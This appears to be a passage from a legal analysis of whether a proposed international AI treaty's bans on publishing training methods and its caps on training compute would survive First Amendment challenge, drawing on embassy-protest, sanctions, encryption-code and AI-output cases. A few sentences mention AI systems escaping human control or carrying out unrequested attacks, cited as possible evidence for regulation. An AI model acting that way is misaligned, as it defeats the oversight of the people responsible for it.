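Under *Reid*, the government cannot use a treaty to set aside the Bill of Rights. But the First Amendment allows some limits on speech when the government has a strong enough reason, and keeping a promise to other countries might be one. A treaty would then help justify a restriction on AI research without overriding any right. The main authority on that argument is the Supreme Court's *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a case about protest signs outside embassies.

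### The law on protest near embassies

Congress passed the law for the District of Columbia in 1938, and it applied within 500 feet of any embassy. One clause banned signs that tended to bring a foreign government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". Courts had read it to cover only signs, not spoken criticism. The other clause made it unlawful for three or more people to gather near an embassy and refuse a police order to leave.

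Michael Boos and Bridget Brooker wanted to stand outside the Soviet embassy with signs reading "Release Sakharov", referring to the dissident physicist, and "Solidarity", the name of Poland's independent trade union. J. Michael Waller wanted to carry one reading "Stop the Killing" outside the Nicaraguan embassy. All three sued to have the law struck down, and the federal government joined the case to defend it.

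The defense relied on Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), which gives each host country a "special duty to take all appropriate steps" to protect embassies from intrusion and damage, and to prevent any "impairment of [their] dignity". The federal appeals court in Washington upheld both clauses in an opinion by Judge Robert Bork. He accepted that the sign ban restricted speech based on its content but found that it served a compelling interest. He traced that interest through the history of diplomatic protection to Article 22.

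The Supreme Court reversed the lower court's ruling on the signs, five to three, and unanimously upheld its ruling on the gatherings. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote the opinion, and Justice Anthony Kennedy took no part.

### Why the sign ban failed and the limit on gatherings survived

The law's defenders first argued that the sign ban was not content-based, because the illegal messages depended on the policies of whichever government occupied the embassy and not on a choice by American officials. O'Connor replied that the law still singled out one category of speech, criticism of foreign governments, and allowed other signs. A statute that let an international agency define restricted AI research would have the same problem. Foreign officials would help choose the topics, but an American prosecutor would still have to read a paper to know whether publishing it was a crime.

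Defenders of the sign ban also compared it to zoning rules for adult cinemas, which the Court had upheld because the city was worried about nearby crime, not the films. O'Connor answered that the sign's message itself offends the diplomat. Only Justices John Paul Stevens and Antonin Scalia joined this part of her opinion, although Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall agreed that the ban was content-based. Her reasoning would make it hard to defend a ban on publishing training methods as a neutral safety rule, because the danger comes from what readers learn.

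Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and O'Connor considered how much weight to give the treaty. She accepted that the United States has "a vital national interest in complying with international law". She noted that the Constitution lets Congress punish offenses against the law of nations, and that the Continental Congress had asked the states to protect ambassadors as early as 1781. She added that, as a practical matter, a country that protects foreign diplomats can expect the same for its own.

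O'Connor quoted Black's sentence from Reid and concluded that an interest does not automatically become compelling because international law recognizes it. The Court did not decide whether international law could ever change the First Amendment analysis. O'Connor assumed that protecting diplomats' dignity was a compelling interest and asked whether the sign ban was narrow enough.

Justice O'Connor pointed to a milder law that Congress itself had passed. In 1972 Congress made it a federal crime to intimidate, coerce, threaten or harass foreign officials, partly to meet the country's international obligations. The original version also punished picketing for those purposes. The Senate had added a sentence providing that nothing in the section should abridge First Amendment rights, but Congress still had doubts about the picketing provision and repealed it in 1976. The remaining law applied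 everywhere in the country except Washington, D.C.

O'Connor saw no reason why Washington needed more than that statute if it was enough to protect foreign consulates in New York. The District replied that it had more embassies, but New York reportedly had more foreign missions of all kinds, and a diplomat's dignity needs the same protection however many embassies a city has. In 1986 Congress had also said that the sign ban might be inconsistent with free speech and had asked the District to review it. The ban failed because a less restrictive alternative was available.

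As written, the clause on gatherings let the police break up any group near an embassy for any reason. The appeals court had narrowed it to cover only groups whose protest was directed at the embassy, and only when the police reasonably believed that the embassy's security or peace was under threat. All eight participating justices upheld that version. O'Connor wrote that the narrowed clause left peaceful gatherings alone and regulated only the place and manner of some demonstrations.

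A court could try to save an AI research ban the same way, by reading it to cover only work that posed a concrete danger. The narrowed statute might be constitutional but prohibit less than the treaty required.

### "The treaty requires it"

If Congress banned publication of more efficient training methods and the government defended the ban only by citing Article VIII of the draft treaty, that defense would probably fail under Boos. A court would give the treaty obligation some weight, but it would still require the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law.

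The government could argue that Boos is different because Article 22 requires "appropriate steps", which left Congress free to choose a mild statute and still comply. Article VIII requires a ban on specified research, so a milder American law would breach the treaty. If a court accepted this argument, the treaty's wording would determine how much speech the First Amendment protected, and a broader treaty would justify a broader ban. That result is hard to reconcile with Reid. A judge would more likely ask whether a milder law would serve the treaty's purpose, which is to prevent superintelligence.

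Gonzales v. O Centro Espírita (2006) suggests that a treaty-based defense needs evidence of the international consequences of granting an exemption. About 130 American members of a Brazilian church drank a sacramental tea containing a hallucinogen covered by a United Nations drug convention. The church sued under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, which applies strict scrutiny to federal burdens on religion. The government claimed a compelling interest in complying with the convention. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a unanimous Court, noted that the government had submitted only two State Department affidavits on the general importance of honoring treaties, and no evidence of what would happen abroad if the church received an exemption.

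The government might have a stronger case under an AI treaty. It could present evidence that China would resume large training runs if American researchers were exempt, and that this would endanger Americans. O'Connor's point about reciprocity supports this argument. But if courts accepted it, a foreign government could make an American speech ban "necessary" by threatening to leave the treaty. Courts have also heard similar warnings that proved exaggerated, such as those about ending military trials of civilians on foreign bases.

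### The International Criminal Court cases

Federal judges have recently weighed a foreign-policy reason for limiting speech that was not based on a treaty. In February 2025 President Trump issued an order imposing sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defense minister. The United States has never joined the ICC. The order also barred Americans from providing services to Khan or for his benefit, and violators risked up to 20 years in prison.

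Two Americans stopped their work with the prosecutor's office and sued in Maine. Matthew Smith's nonprofit had given the office evidence of atrocities against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. Akila Radhakrishnan, a lawyer, had worked with it on sexual violence in Afghanistan. The government said it was protecting American and allied personnel from prosecution by a court whose authority their countries had not accepted.

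Judge Nancy Torresen ruled for the plaintiffs in July 2025. In her *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Maine, 2025), she assumed, much as O'Connor had, that the government's interest was important. She found that the ban would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny because the government had not explained how evidence about Myanmar, for example, threatened any American or allied soldier. Her injunction protected only the two plaintiffs. As of June 2026, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Smith v. Trump* listed no appeal and no ruling on the government's motion to dismiss.

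In New York, Judge Jesse Furman went further in Rona v. Trump, a suit by two law professors. According to the SDNY Blog's *Judge Furman Permanently Enjoins Executive Order Penalizing Providing Services to Sanctioned Persons*, he applied strict scrutiny and noted that the order seemed to bar help even with prosecutions that the United States had supported, such as those over Ukraine. The government cited the Treasury's statement on its website that it does not sanction protected speech, but Furman refused to make First Amendment rights depend on that assurance.

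On November 23, 2026, in a case brought by two advocacy groups, Furman extended the protection to all Americans. Hurowitz (2026), in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine*, describes it as the first ruling against the sanctions to apply that broadly. The government can still appeal. According to JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*, Furman refused the same day to block the sanctions on three ICC judges because he was not free to second-guess the president's decision to impose them.

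An AI law could fail for the same reason as the services ban. If Congress prohibited all assistance to foreign laboratories that broke the treaty, the law would cover an American who advised one of them on how to shut down a dangerous system. Sanctions on the laboratory itself would be much less vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

A president who relied on an executive agreement without a new statute would also be limited by the emergency powers law behind the ICC order, which does not let the president restrict the export of "information or informational materials". The Treasury does not apply this exemption to material that does not yet fully exist when the parties make their deal. On that reading, a president still could not stop the export of a finished paper, but he might be able to stop an American from writing one to order for a foreign laboratory. Torresen did not rule on this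 point.

### Proof of catastrophic risk

The American Civil Liberties Union's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Their Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), filed in the Maine case, argued that the president's order lacked evidence like the congressional findings and sworn State Department declaration that supported the terrorism statute in Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010). Congress could build such a record for an AI treaty, but it would have to show the danger itself, and Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011) shows how demanding a court can be about such proof.

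California had banned the sale of violent video games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000. The Supreme Court struck the law down, seven to two. Scalia, writing for five justices, required the state to identify an "actual problem" and to show that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. California admitted that it could not prove that the games caused violence and asked the Court to defer to the legislature's prediction. Scalia refused, writing that "ambiguous proof will not suffice". The state's psychological studies found correlations, but the effects were small and similar to those of violent cartoons. The law did not restrict those cartoons, which made him doubt that California was pursuing the interest it claimed.

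Brown, read strictly, would be very hard to satisfy for a harm that has never happened. Scientists could study children who played violent games, but they can't observe the effects of a superintelligence that hasn't been built. Experts also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and under Brown the government bears the risk of that uncertainty.

The government could reasonably answer that preventing mass death is a compelling interest, and that a rule requiring proof of causation would forbid it to prevent any disaster before it first occurred. The Court has also not always required hard data. In Williams-Yulee, the case on judicial candidates' fundraising, Roberts accepted public confidence in judges as a compelling interest, though he conceded that it was hard to prove with documentary evidence. In TikTok v. Garland (2025), the Court accepted the government's prediction about what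 China might do with Americans' data, though it applied only intermediate scrutiny.

In Dennis v. United States (1951), four justices voted to uphold the convictions of Communist Party leaders after asking whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction. That formula would favor an AI research ban, since extinction is grave enough that even a small chance of it would weigh heavily. But the Court moved away from letting severity make up for low likelihood, and since Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969) the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A technical paper is not advocacy, so Brandenburg would not directly control, but judges may still be reluctant to uphold a ban on the basis of severity alone.

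The government may find it hardest to prove the link between publication and catastrophe. It would have to explain why limits on chips and training runs, which restrict much less speech, were not enough. Its best argument is that better algorithms would weaken those limits every year, as the estimate MIRI cites implies. But that estimate combines all sources of improvement without separating out the contribution of published papers. A court might uphold a ban on a few well-defined methods but reject one that covered a whole field of research.

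The treaty would help the government in a way that Boos did not consider. If only the United States banned publishing a method, researchers in other countries could still publish it, and Americans would lose their freedom to speak with little gain in safety. The American restriction would be more likely to work if most countries with capable laboratories enforced the same ban. The government could then defend the restriction by trying to prove the treaty's effects abroad, instead of relying on its promise to other countries. Each important country that stayed out would weaken this argument.

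### Reservations

American negotiators have mostly avoided such conflicts through reservations, which are statements a country makes when it joins a treaty that exclude or change the effect of a provision for that country.

Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires countries to prohibit propaganda for war and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The First Amendment protects much of this speech, so when the United States ratified the covenant in 1992, it left its speech law unchanged and stated that the article did not authorize or require any restriction on constitutionally protected speech.

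The Genocide Convention requires countries to punish direct and public incitement to genocide. The 1988 US constitutional reservation, often called a proviso, subjects the whole convention to the Constitution "as interpreted by the United States". Congress then made incitement to genocide a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

Several European governments objected to the reservation. Britain complained that it left unclear which obligations the United States had accepted. Denmark cited the rule that a country may not use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

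Some treaties, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, forbid reservations to their articles, so in 1997 the Senate put the same constitutional proviso into its resolution of consent to the Convention as a condition. The president and American courts can learn from such a condition how the Senate understood the treaty, but it gives other countries less notice than a reservation would and has less effect on what the United States owes them.

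### Breach abroad after a ruling at home

An American court ruling against the research ban would put the United States in breach of the treaty unless it had made a valid reservation. Under international law, a country is responsible for the acts of its courts as well as its executive. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a party also may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The United States has not ratified that convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

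The convention has a narrow exception for consent that plainly violated a fundamental rule about a country's power to make treaties. The United States could argue that the violation was plain because everyone knows about the First Amendment. That argument would be weak if the president and Senate had approved the treaty, presumably after telling other governments that it was constitutional.

The aftermath of Medellín illustrates the separation between domestic and international law, because the Supreme Court and the International Court of Justice were each right under the law they applied. Texas executed José Medellín in August 2008, a few months after the Supreme Court's ruling. In January 2009 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had breached the court's order to prevent the execution while further proceedings were pending, and added that its 2004 judgment still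 bound the United States.

Under an AI treaty, the other countries would have more to lose. They could suspend their own obligations toward the United States if its breach were serious enough, and the November text would allow sanctions and stronger measures. The United States could seek a constitutional amendment, renegotiate or withdraw.

A reservation would avoid the breach, but it would do more damage here than in the human rights treaties. If the United States tolerates hateful speech, other countries can still enforce their own bans at home, and the harm stays mostly local. But a training algorithm published in California is available everywhere within minutes. The reservation would also exempt researchers in a country with many of the leading laboratories, and other governments could claim the same exception in their dealings with the United States. Those governments might reasonably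 argue that the reservation defeats the treaty's purpose, and international law does not permit such reservations.

Negotiators have two other models. The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking requires countries to criminalize public incitement to drug offenses "subject to [their] constitutional principles", so no country needs a reservation. But every country gets the exception, including those whose courts would never enforce such principles against the government. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime left racist and xenophobic material to a separate protocol, and the United States joined the convention but not the protocol. An AI treaty could likewise put its limits on publication and teaching in a separate protocol. The United States could then accept the training caps and inspections, but its researchers would stay free to publish methods that made the caps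 less effective.

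## The encryption cases: whether a cap on training limits speech

A treaty that capped training but let researchers publish would avoid much of the First Amendment difficulty if training is not itself speech, a question the Supreme Court has never decided. The closest precedents are three federal appeals from 1999 to 2001, two about encryption programs and one about a program that unlocked DVDs. Each court had to decide how the First Amendment treats text that people can read and that also controls a computer.

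### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He described it in a paper and in two programs written in C, and later added instructions in English. When he asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish them, officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he could not "export" any version without a license. After he sued, they conceded that the paper was exempt. President Clinton then moved control of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules treated posting encryption software online as an export if foreigners could reach it.

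The case depended on the difference between source code and object code. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, which trained people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes.

The government argued that it was controlling what source code does, not the ideas in it. In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher rejected that argument for a two-to-one majority. She wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and that speech does not lose its protection because it also has a function. Bernstein had left out a component of his program, Snuffle, so the version he submitted could not encrypt anything.

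Since the source code was expression, the license rule was a prior restraint, and it gave officials too much discretion. They could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a final refusal in court.

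Fletcher limited the ruling to source code as cryptographers use it. In a footnote she expressed no opinion on object code, which Snuffle did not involve. Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, agreed that academics sometimes use source code to convey ideas, but he thought its value usually lay in the task it performs, which made it "more like conduct than speech".

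Fletcher's opinion does not bind any court today. On September 30, 1999, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and their order withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The larger panel never ruled. The Commerce Department amended its rules in January 2000. According to the law professor Robert Post (2000), the court dismissed the appeal on April 11 and returned the case to the trial court. Lawyers can still cite Fletcher's reasoning for its persuasive value.

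A week before that dismissal, the Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). That decision still binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to the license rules. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a license to export the same chapter in electronic form.

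Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that courts should consider its function when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. For that step he cited the test from O'Brien, the draft-card case, which requires the government to show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural", and that its rule will reduce them directly. Because the rules had changed, the panel sent the case back without deciding whether the license rule passed the test.

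In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a court applied this kind of test in full and ruled against the speaker. Eric Corley published *2600*, a magazine for hackers. In November 1999 he posted on its website a program called DeCSS, which breaks the encryption on DVDs, and links to other sites that offered it. Eight film studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing such tools.

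The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that code can be speech, including object code. Judge Jon Newman reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, although few people could read it. But he upheld an injunction against both posting the DeCSS program and linking to it. A recipe has no effect until a person reads it and acts, while anyone can run DeCSS without understanding it. The injunction targeted what the program does, so it was content-neutral and had to pass only intermediate scrutiny.

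Later courts have mostly ruled the same way. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists decisions that upheld restrictions on the code for 3D-printed guns and an engineer's indictment for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactors. The judges disagreed about whether software is speech, but they accepted the government's reasons for regulating what the software does. Aaron Scher works at MIRI and co-wrote its November text, so he has an interest in finding AI limits lawful, though the paper also identifies several limits that courts might strike down.

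### Training code and the act of training

The cap in Article IV of the draft treaty does not stop anyone from writing training code. An engineer could write a program for a run of 10^26 FLOP, print it and hand out copies, and she would break the cap only by running the program on enough chips. The separate limits on research in Article VIII might still apply to writing or sharing it.

Training code has a strong claim to protection as text. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and learn them in graduate courses. *Junger* supports this conclusion, because training code, like the encryption code in that case, is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. Mark and Scher add that a company's private code may have a weaker claim than an academic's.

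The act of training is harder to classify. Defenders of training can cite cases that protect the steps people take to make speech. In ACLU v. Alvarez (2012), a federal appeals court in Chicago blocked Illinois from prosecuting people who openly recorded the police in public, reasoning that a right to publish a recording would mean little without a right to make it. In Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for drug marketing, and the majority treated creating and spreading information as speech. Training similarly creates something new from information, mostly text that people wrote.

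*Alvarez* protects recording because the recording is speech. The argument that training is protected therefore depends on whether the finished model, or the text it produces, is speech. If neither is, training resembles other industrial processes that use information.

The scientific value of a training run doesn't settle whether a cap on training limits speech. Researchers learn from experiments on dangerous pathogens, but Congress still limits who may possess them. Fletcher valued source code partly because other cryptographers could compile it and test the method. But her opinion protected the exchange of the text, and it does not suggest that a scientist may run any experiment the text describes.

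### Model weights

Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. A large model can have trillions of them. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because researchers do not discuss them number by number and nobody uses them to express an idea to another person. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*. But Judge Fletcher's footnote in that case left open whether object code is protected, and *Corley* supports protecting it, so the comparison is weaker than they suggest.

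Their observation about how people use weights is more persuasive. Even under *Corley*, code has to convey information to someone to count as speech. A programmer can work out from object code what a program does, but researchers understand very little of a large model's weights. Weights do convey something to specialists who study them to learn how a model reasons, and those specialists might claim protection for sharing the weights.

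A defender of weights could also argue that they can be protected speech even if nobody can read them. People buy video games as object code and experience them by playing, and in Brown, the case about violent games, the Supreme Court protected games without asking whether players could read the code. If the text a model generates is also speech, the file that generates it might share that protection.

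The law professor Peter Salib rejects the comparison in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, published in the *Washington University Law Review*. His example is the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player is a border guard in a totalitarian state. The designer chose the setting and events to convey a view of such states, and even the random encounters stay within that story. A company that trains a general model, by contrast, wants it to be able to discuss any subject, including many on which the company has no view.

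Whether model weights count as speech matters less for the training cap than it would for a ban on releasing them. If Congress made it a crime to post weights online, a court would have to decide whether posting them is publication. The cap stops developers from creating certain weights, so the dispute would center on the act of training.

### What models write and what developers choose

Scholars who think the First Amendment protects AI outputs disagree about whose rights are involved. The program has no rights. Salib argues that nobody communicates when a model answers a question, because its developers didn't write the answer and often couldn't have predicted it, and the user asked because she didn't know it. He compares the developer to a parent, who influences a child but does not speak through her. On his account, a company cannot claim the outputs as its speech either, because its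 speech rights derive from those of the people who make up the company.

Salib still gives outputs some protection. When Americans want to read speech by someone without First Amendment rights, he would uphold a restriction with a "legitimate" and "bona fide" purpose, which is close to the test the Supreme Court used for the Belgian lecturer in Kleindienst v. Mandel. When people use a model as a writing tool, he would apply intermediate scrutiny.

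Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reached a more protective conclusion in their 2023 essay *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. They suggested that developers' rights might protect some outputs, but gave more weight to users' right to read what a model writes and to use it in composing their own speech. Salib groups them with scholars who treat outputs as the developer's speech, so his strongest criticism does not address their main argument. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, but deny that the model itself has rights.

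In *AI + 1A*, Corbin Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the First Amendment protects both AI companies and their users. He says readers have a right to receive information whatever its origin. He relies on Lamont, the case about communist mail, and on Smith v. California (1959), in which the Supreme Court reversed a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that if sellers were responsible for every book in stock, regardless of what they knew, they would offer fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold thinks restrictions on AI companies would have the same effect.

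He also argues that developers act as editors when they choose training data, set goals for a model's behavior and decide what it should refuse to say. He relies on Moody v. NetChoice (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms remove or rank posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards.

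*Moody* fits some developers' choices better than others. A platform displays the posts it selects, but a model's users never see its training data, and much of the selection is automatic. Rules about what a model should refuse to say look more like a platform's standards for posts. Kagan also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring, doubted that a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves judgments about posts to an AI system instead of a person. Barthold thinks that distinction is legally wrong and unworkable in practice.

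A lower court has hesitated to treat a language model's outputs as speech. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida rejected the defendants' request to dismiss her claims on First Amendment grounds. The judge wrote that the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed that ruling.

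A 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Defense Department brought the same disagreement to a wider public. Anthropic had refused to remove limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it sued after the government retaliated. *A First Amendment Right Not To Use AI for Evil?* (Brown, 2026) reports that the law professor Jess Miers argued that choosing training data is an editorial act. Alan Rozenshtein, another law professor, replied that protection for outputs rests on listeners, and that outputs a military system acts on are conduct. He warned that treating everything an AI does as speech would make large parts of the economy impossible to regulate.

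Rozenshtein's distinction seems the most workable for a treaty statute. A model that writes an essay for a reader produces speech, but one that enters commands into a power company's computers is acting, even though its commands are text. The Second Circuit drew a similar line in Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli (2000) when it denied full protection to software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, because the seller marketed it as a system for them to follow without using their own judgment.

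### Whether the cap needs First Amendment review

Even if outputs were fully protected, a law would not need First Amendment review just because it made some speech more expensive or impossible. Arcara v. Cloud Books (1986) concerned an adult bookstore near Buffalo where investigators had seen prostitution and public sex. The county district attorney sought to close the building for a year under a public health law. The store's owners argued that closing a bookstore limits speech, but the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the First Amendment did not apply because the government was responding to prostitution, which had nothing to do with selling books.

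If training is an industrial process, the cap is even easier to uphold than the store's closure. The store's customers lost access to books that already existed, while AI users would keep existing models and lose only those that companies had not yet trained. Barthold's argument from Smith is also weaker against a cap, because a developer's liability would depend on the amount of computing, whereas the bookseller's depended on what was in the books.

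*Arcara* allows First Amendment review if the conduct that brings the penalty has a significant expressive element, or if a law that seems unrelated to speech inevitably singles out people engaged in expression. A developer could argue that training meets the first condition because it expresses the developer's editorial choices. For the second, it could cite *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), where the Supreme Court struck down a tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. Because the tax exempted small users, only 14 of the state's 388 paid newspapers owed anything in 1974.

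A training cap would also affect a few large companies, many of which use their biggest runs to build systems that produce language. But Minnesota taxed materials used for publishing, while the draft treaty's cap covers any AI training above the threshold, whether the model writes essays, predicts the weather or designs proteins. The government would weaken this distinction if it exempted everything except language models.

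TikTok v. Garland (2025) suggests that a court might avoid choosing between these views. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose the American services that kept it running in the United States. When TikTok and some of its users sued, the Supreme Court observed that it had no clear framework for laws that regulate nonexpressive activity but fall heavily on people who speak. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, chose intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law unanimously. A court reviewing a cap could do the same and decide the case under O'Brien.

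### The 10^24 cap under O'Brien

O'Brien sets four requirements for a law that regulates conduct and incidentally limits speech. First, the government must have constitutional power to pass the law. The commerce power should be enough for the cap.

The law must also advance an important interest. Mark and Scher note that courts have accepted highway safety and energy conservation as important, and preventing a catastrophe is at least as important. The dispute would be over proof, because a developer would quote *Junger* on conjectural harms and point out that no AI system has caused the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent.

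The government would cite *TikTok* in response. In that case, it could not show that China had used the app's data to spy on or blackmail Americans, but it could show that the app collected extensive data on 170 million American users and that Chinese law could compel ByteDance to hand it over. The Court accepted the inference that China might misuse the data and wrote that lawmakers often must forecast events without complete evidence. Supporters of a cap would need comparable facts to support their forecast, such as tests in which models escaped their controls or carried out attacks nobody had requested.

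A developer could also argue that the cap would do little good, because it would forbid some new training runs smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3 while leaving models like DeepSeek-V3 in use. The government could reply that algorithms improve, so a new run of the same size could create a more dangerous system, but it would need evidence of that trend.

The third requirement is that the interest be unrelated to suppressing expression. In Texas v. Johnson (1989), the Supreme Court refused to apply O'Brien to the conviction of a man who had burned a flag, because Texas was concerned about the message. If Congress justified a training cap by saying that powerful models would spread propaganda or persuade people of falsehoods, a developer could argue that the real target was speech. Findings about systems that evade human control or break into computers would be safer.

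The government faced this problem in *TikTok* too, because it had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw on the app. The Court relied on the data-collection reason and concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. Congress should not count on a court to do the same for the AI statute, but it could help by stating in the statute that the risk of losing control of a system was sufficient reason by itself to pass it.

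Finally, *O'Brien* requires that the limit on speech be no greater than the government's interest requires. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Court explained that the government need not choose the least restrictive option, and *TikTok* repeated the point. A cap at 10^24 would therefore not fail merely because other proposals are less strict. The government would have to explain why a higher cap would serve its interest less well and show that its own cap did not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

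McCullen v. Coakley (2014) shows that this requirement still has some force. Massachusetts barred people from standing within 35 feet of the entrance to an abortion clinic. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and struck down the law because the state had not seriously tried narrower measures, such as prosecuting people who blocked doors. A developer would ask why Congress had not tried safety tests before release, secure data centers or a higher cap. The government could answer that a test after training may come too late if the danger is a system that escapes control. It would still need to explain why a cap on training must be set at 10^24.

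The speech that a cap would still allow would help the government's case. Researchers could write and publish, subject to any other limits in the statute, and everyone could use existing models. Laboratories could also keep doing small training runs without permission. Opponents might cite City of Ladue v. Gilleo (1994), where the Court struck down a town's ban on most signs at private homes because it closed off an important medium. The cap would hold one medium at its present level, which is a real burden but a smaller one than a ban.

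The 10^24 cap would probably survive. The post-training cap of 10^23 is somewhat more vulnerable, because much of the work that *Moody* might protect happens then, when developers shape a model's tone, its refusals and its handling of disputed questions. A company that had exhausted its allowance could no longer make such changes, and might argue that the government had frozen its editorial policy. If the treaty partners agreed, Congress could reduce the risk by exempting small corrections from the limit.

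### A ban defined by what a model can say or do

A FLOP count is a crude measure of danger. A limit based on it would forbid a harmless weather model above the threshold and permit a dangerous biological model below it. A law aimed at dangerous abilities would cover fewer harmless systems, but it could be harder to defend because officials would have to examine the model's output.

Salib believes that effective safety laws must regulate outputs. Developers do not write a model's internal rules and cannot read them, so regulators have to test what it produces. He also thinks the law needs a margin of safety because users find ways around a model's refusals. A regulator may need to act when a model gives instructions for rat poison or tear gas, well before it explains how to make the nerve agent VX. If outputs are protected speech, such a rule would face strict scrutiny, and the margin would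 make it vulnerable because it forbids more than the most dangerous text. His argument that outputs are not protected speech is meant to avoid this result.

Mark and Scher expect courts might treat some safety tests as content-based, because the tests examine text. They also acknowledge that training a model to avoid dangerous answers can change what it says about unrelated subjects. They hope courts will view rules against weapons instructions as limits on conduct. But someone who publishes the same instructions on paper is speaking, and a judge may ask why using a machine should change that.

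Whether a cap on training limits speech depends on how the law defines the ability it targets. Suppose Congress banned models that can break into a protected network without human help. The regulator could measure whether the network was breached, and the content of the model's text would hardly matter. If Congress banned models that can persuade voters, the regulator would have to judge how words affect listeners, which is the kind of judgment courts most distrust under the First Amendment. Weapons instructions fall between these examples because the harm is physical, but a reader has to act on the text to cause it.

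The difference between strict and intermediate scrutiny gives the drafters a reason to keep the cap, even though a test of a model's abilities would be more precise. Imprecise rules usually fail strict scrutiny, but intermediate scrutiny allows some imprecision. A rule that counts arithmetic operations also gives officials no opportunity to favor one viewpoint.

State laws have already led to court disputes over content. In April 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Colorado over SB 24-205, which requires developers and users of certain "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to the R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, which sympathizes with the company, xAI claims that the law violates the First Amendment by pressing developers to alter training, prompts and outputs to suit the state's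 moral views. xAI could hardly make that argument against a limit on FLOP, which applies equally whatever views a model expresses.

xAI had already sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It claimed that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets, but in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. That was a preliminary decision about disclosure, so it offers only limited guidance on the draft treaty's reporting rules and none on the cap itself.

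### The June 2026 export controls

The federal government can restrict a model quickly and without a new statute. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans. The rules that Bernstein challenged likewise treated a disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a control on foreigners could restrict domestic speech.

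The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had also opposed the encryption controls in the 1990s, objected that code is still speech. It reported the government's stated fear that the models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. But it argued that competing models with similar abilities faced only a voluntary system, in which companies submit models for government testing 30 days before release. It also suspected retaliation, because the administration had earlier labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the dispute over military uses. A court had temporarily blocked those sanctions.

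The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had forced the shutdown without a public explanation. It argued that AI tools are speech because they represent their developers' choices and help users express themselves, and that one official's decision should not be able to silence a model.

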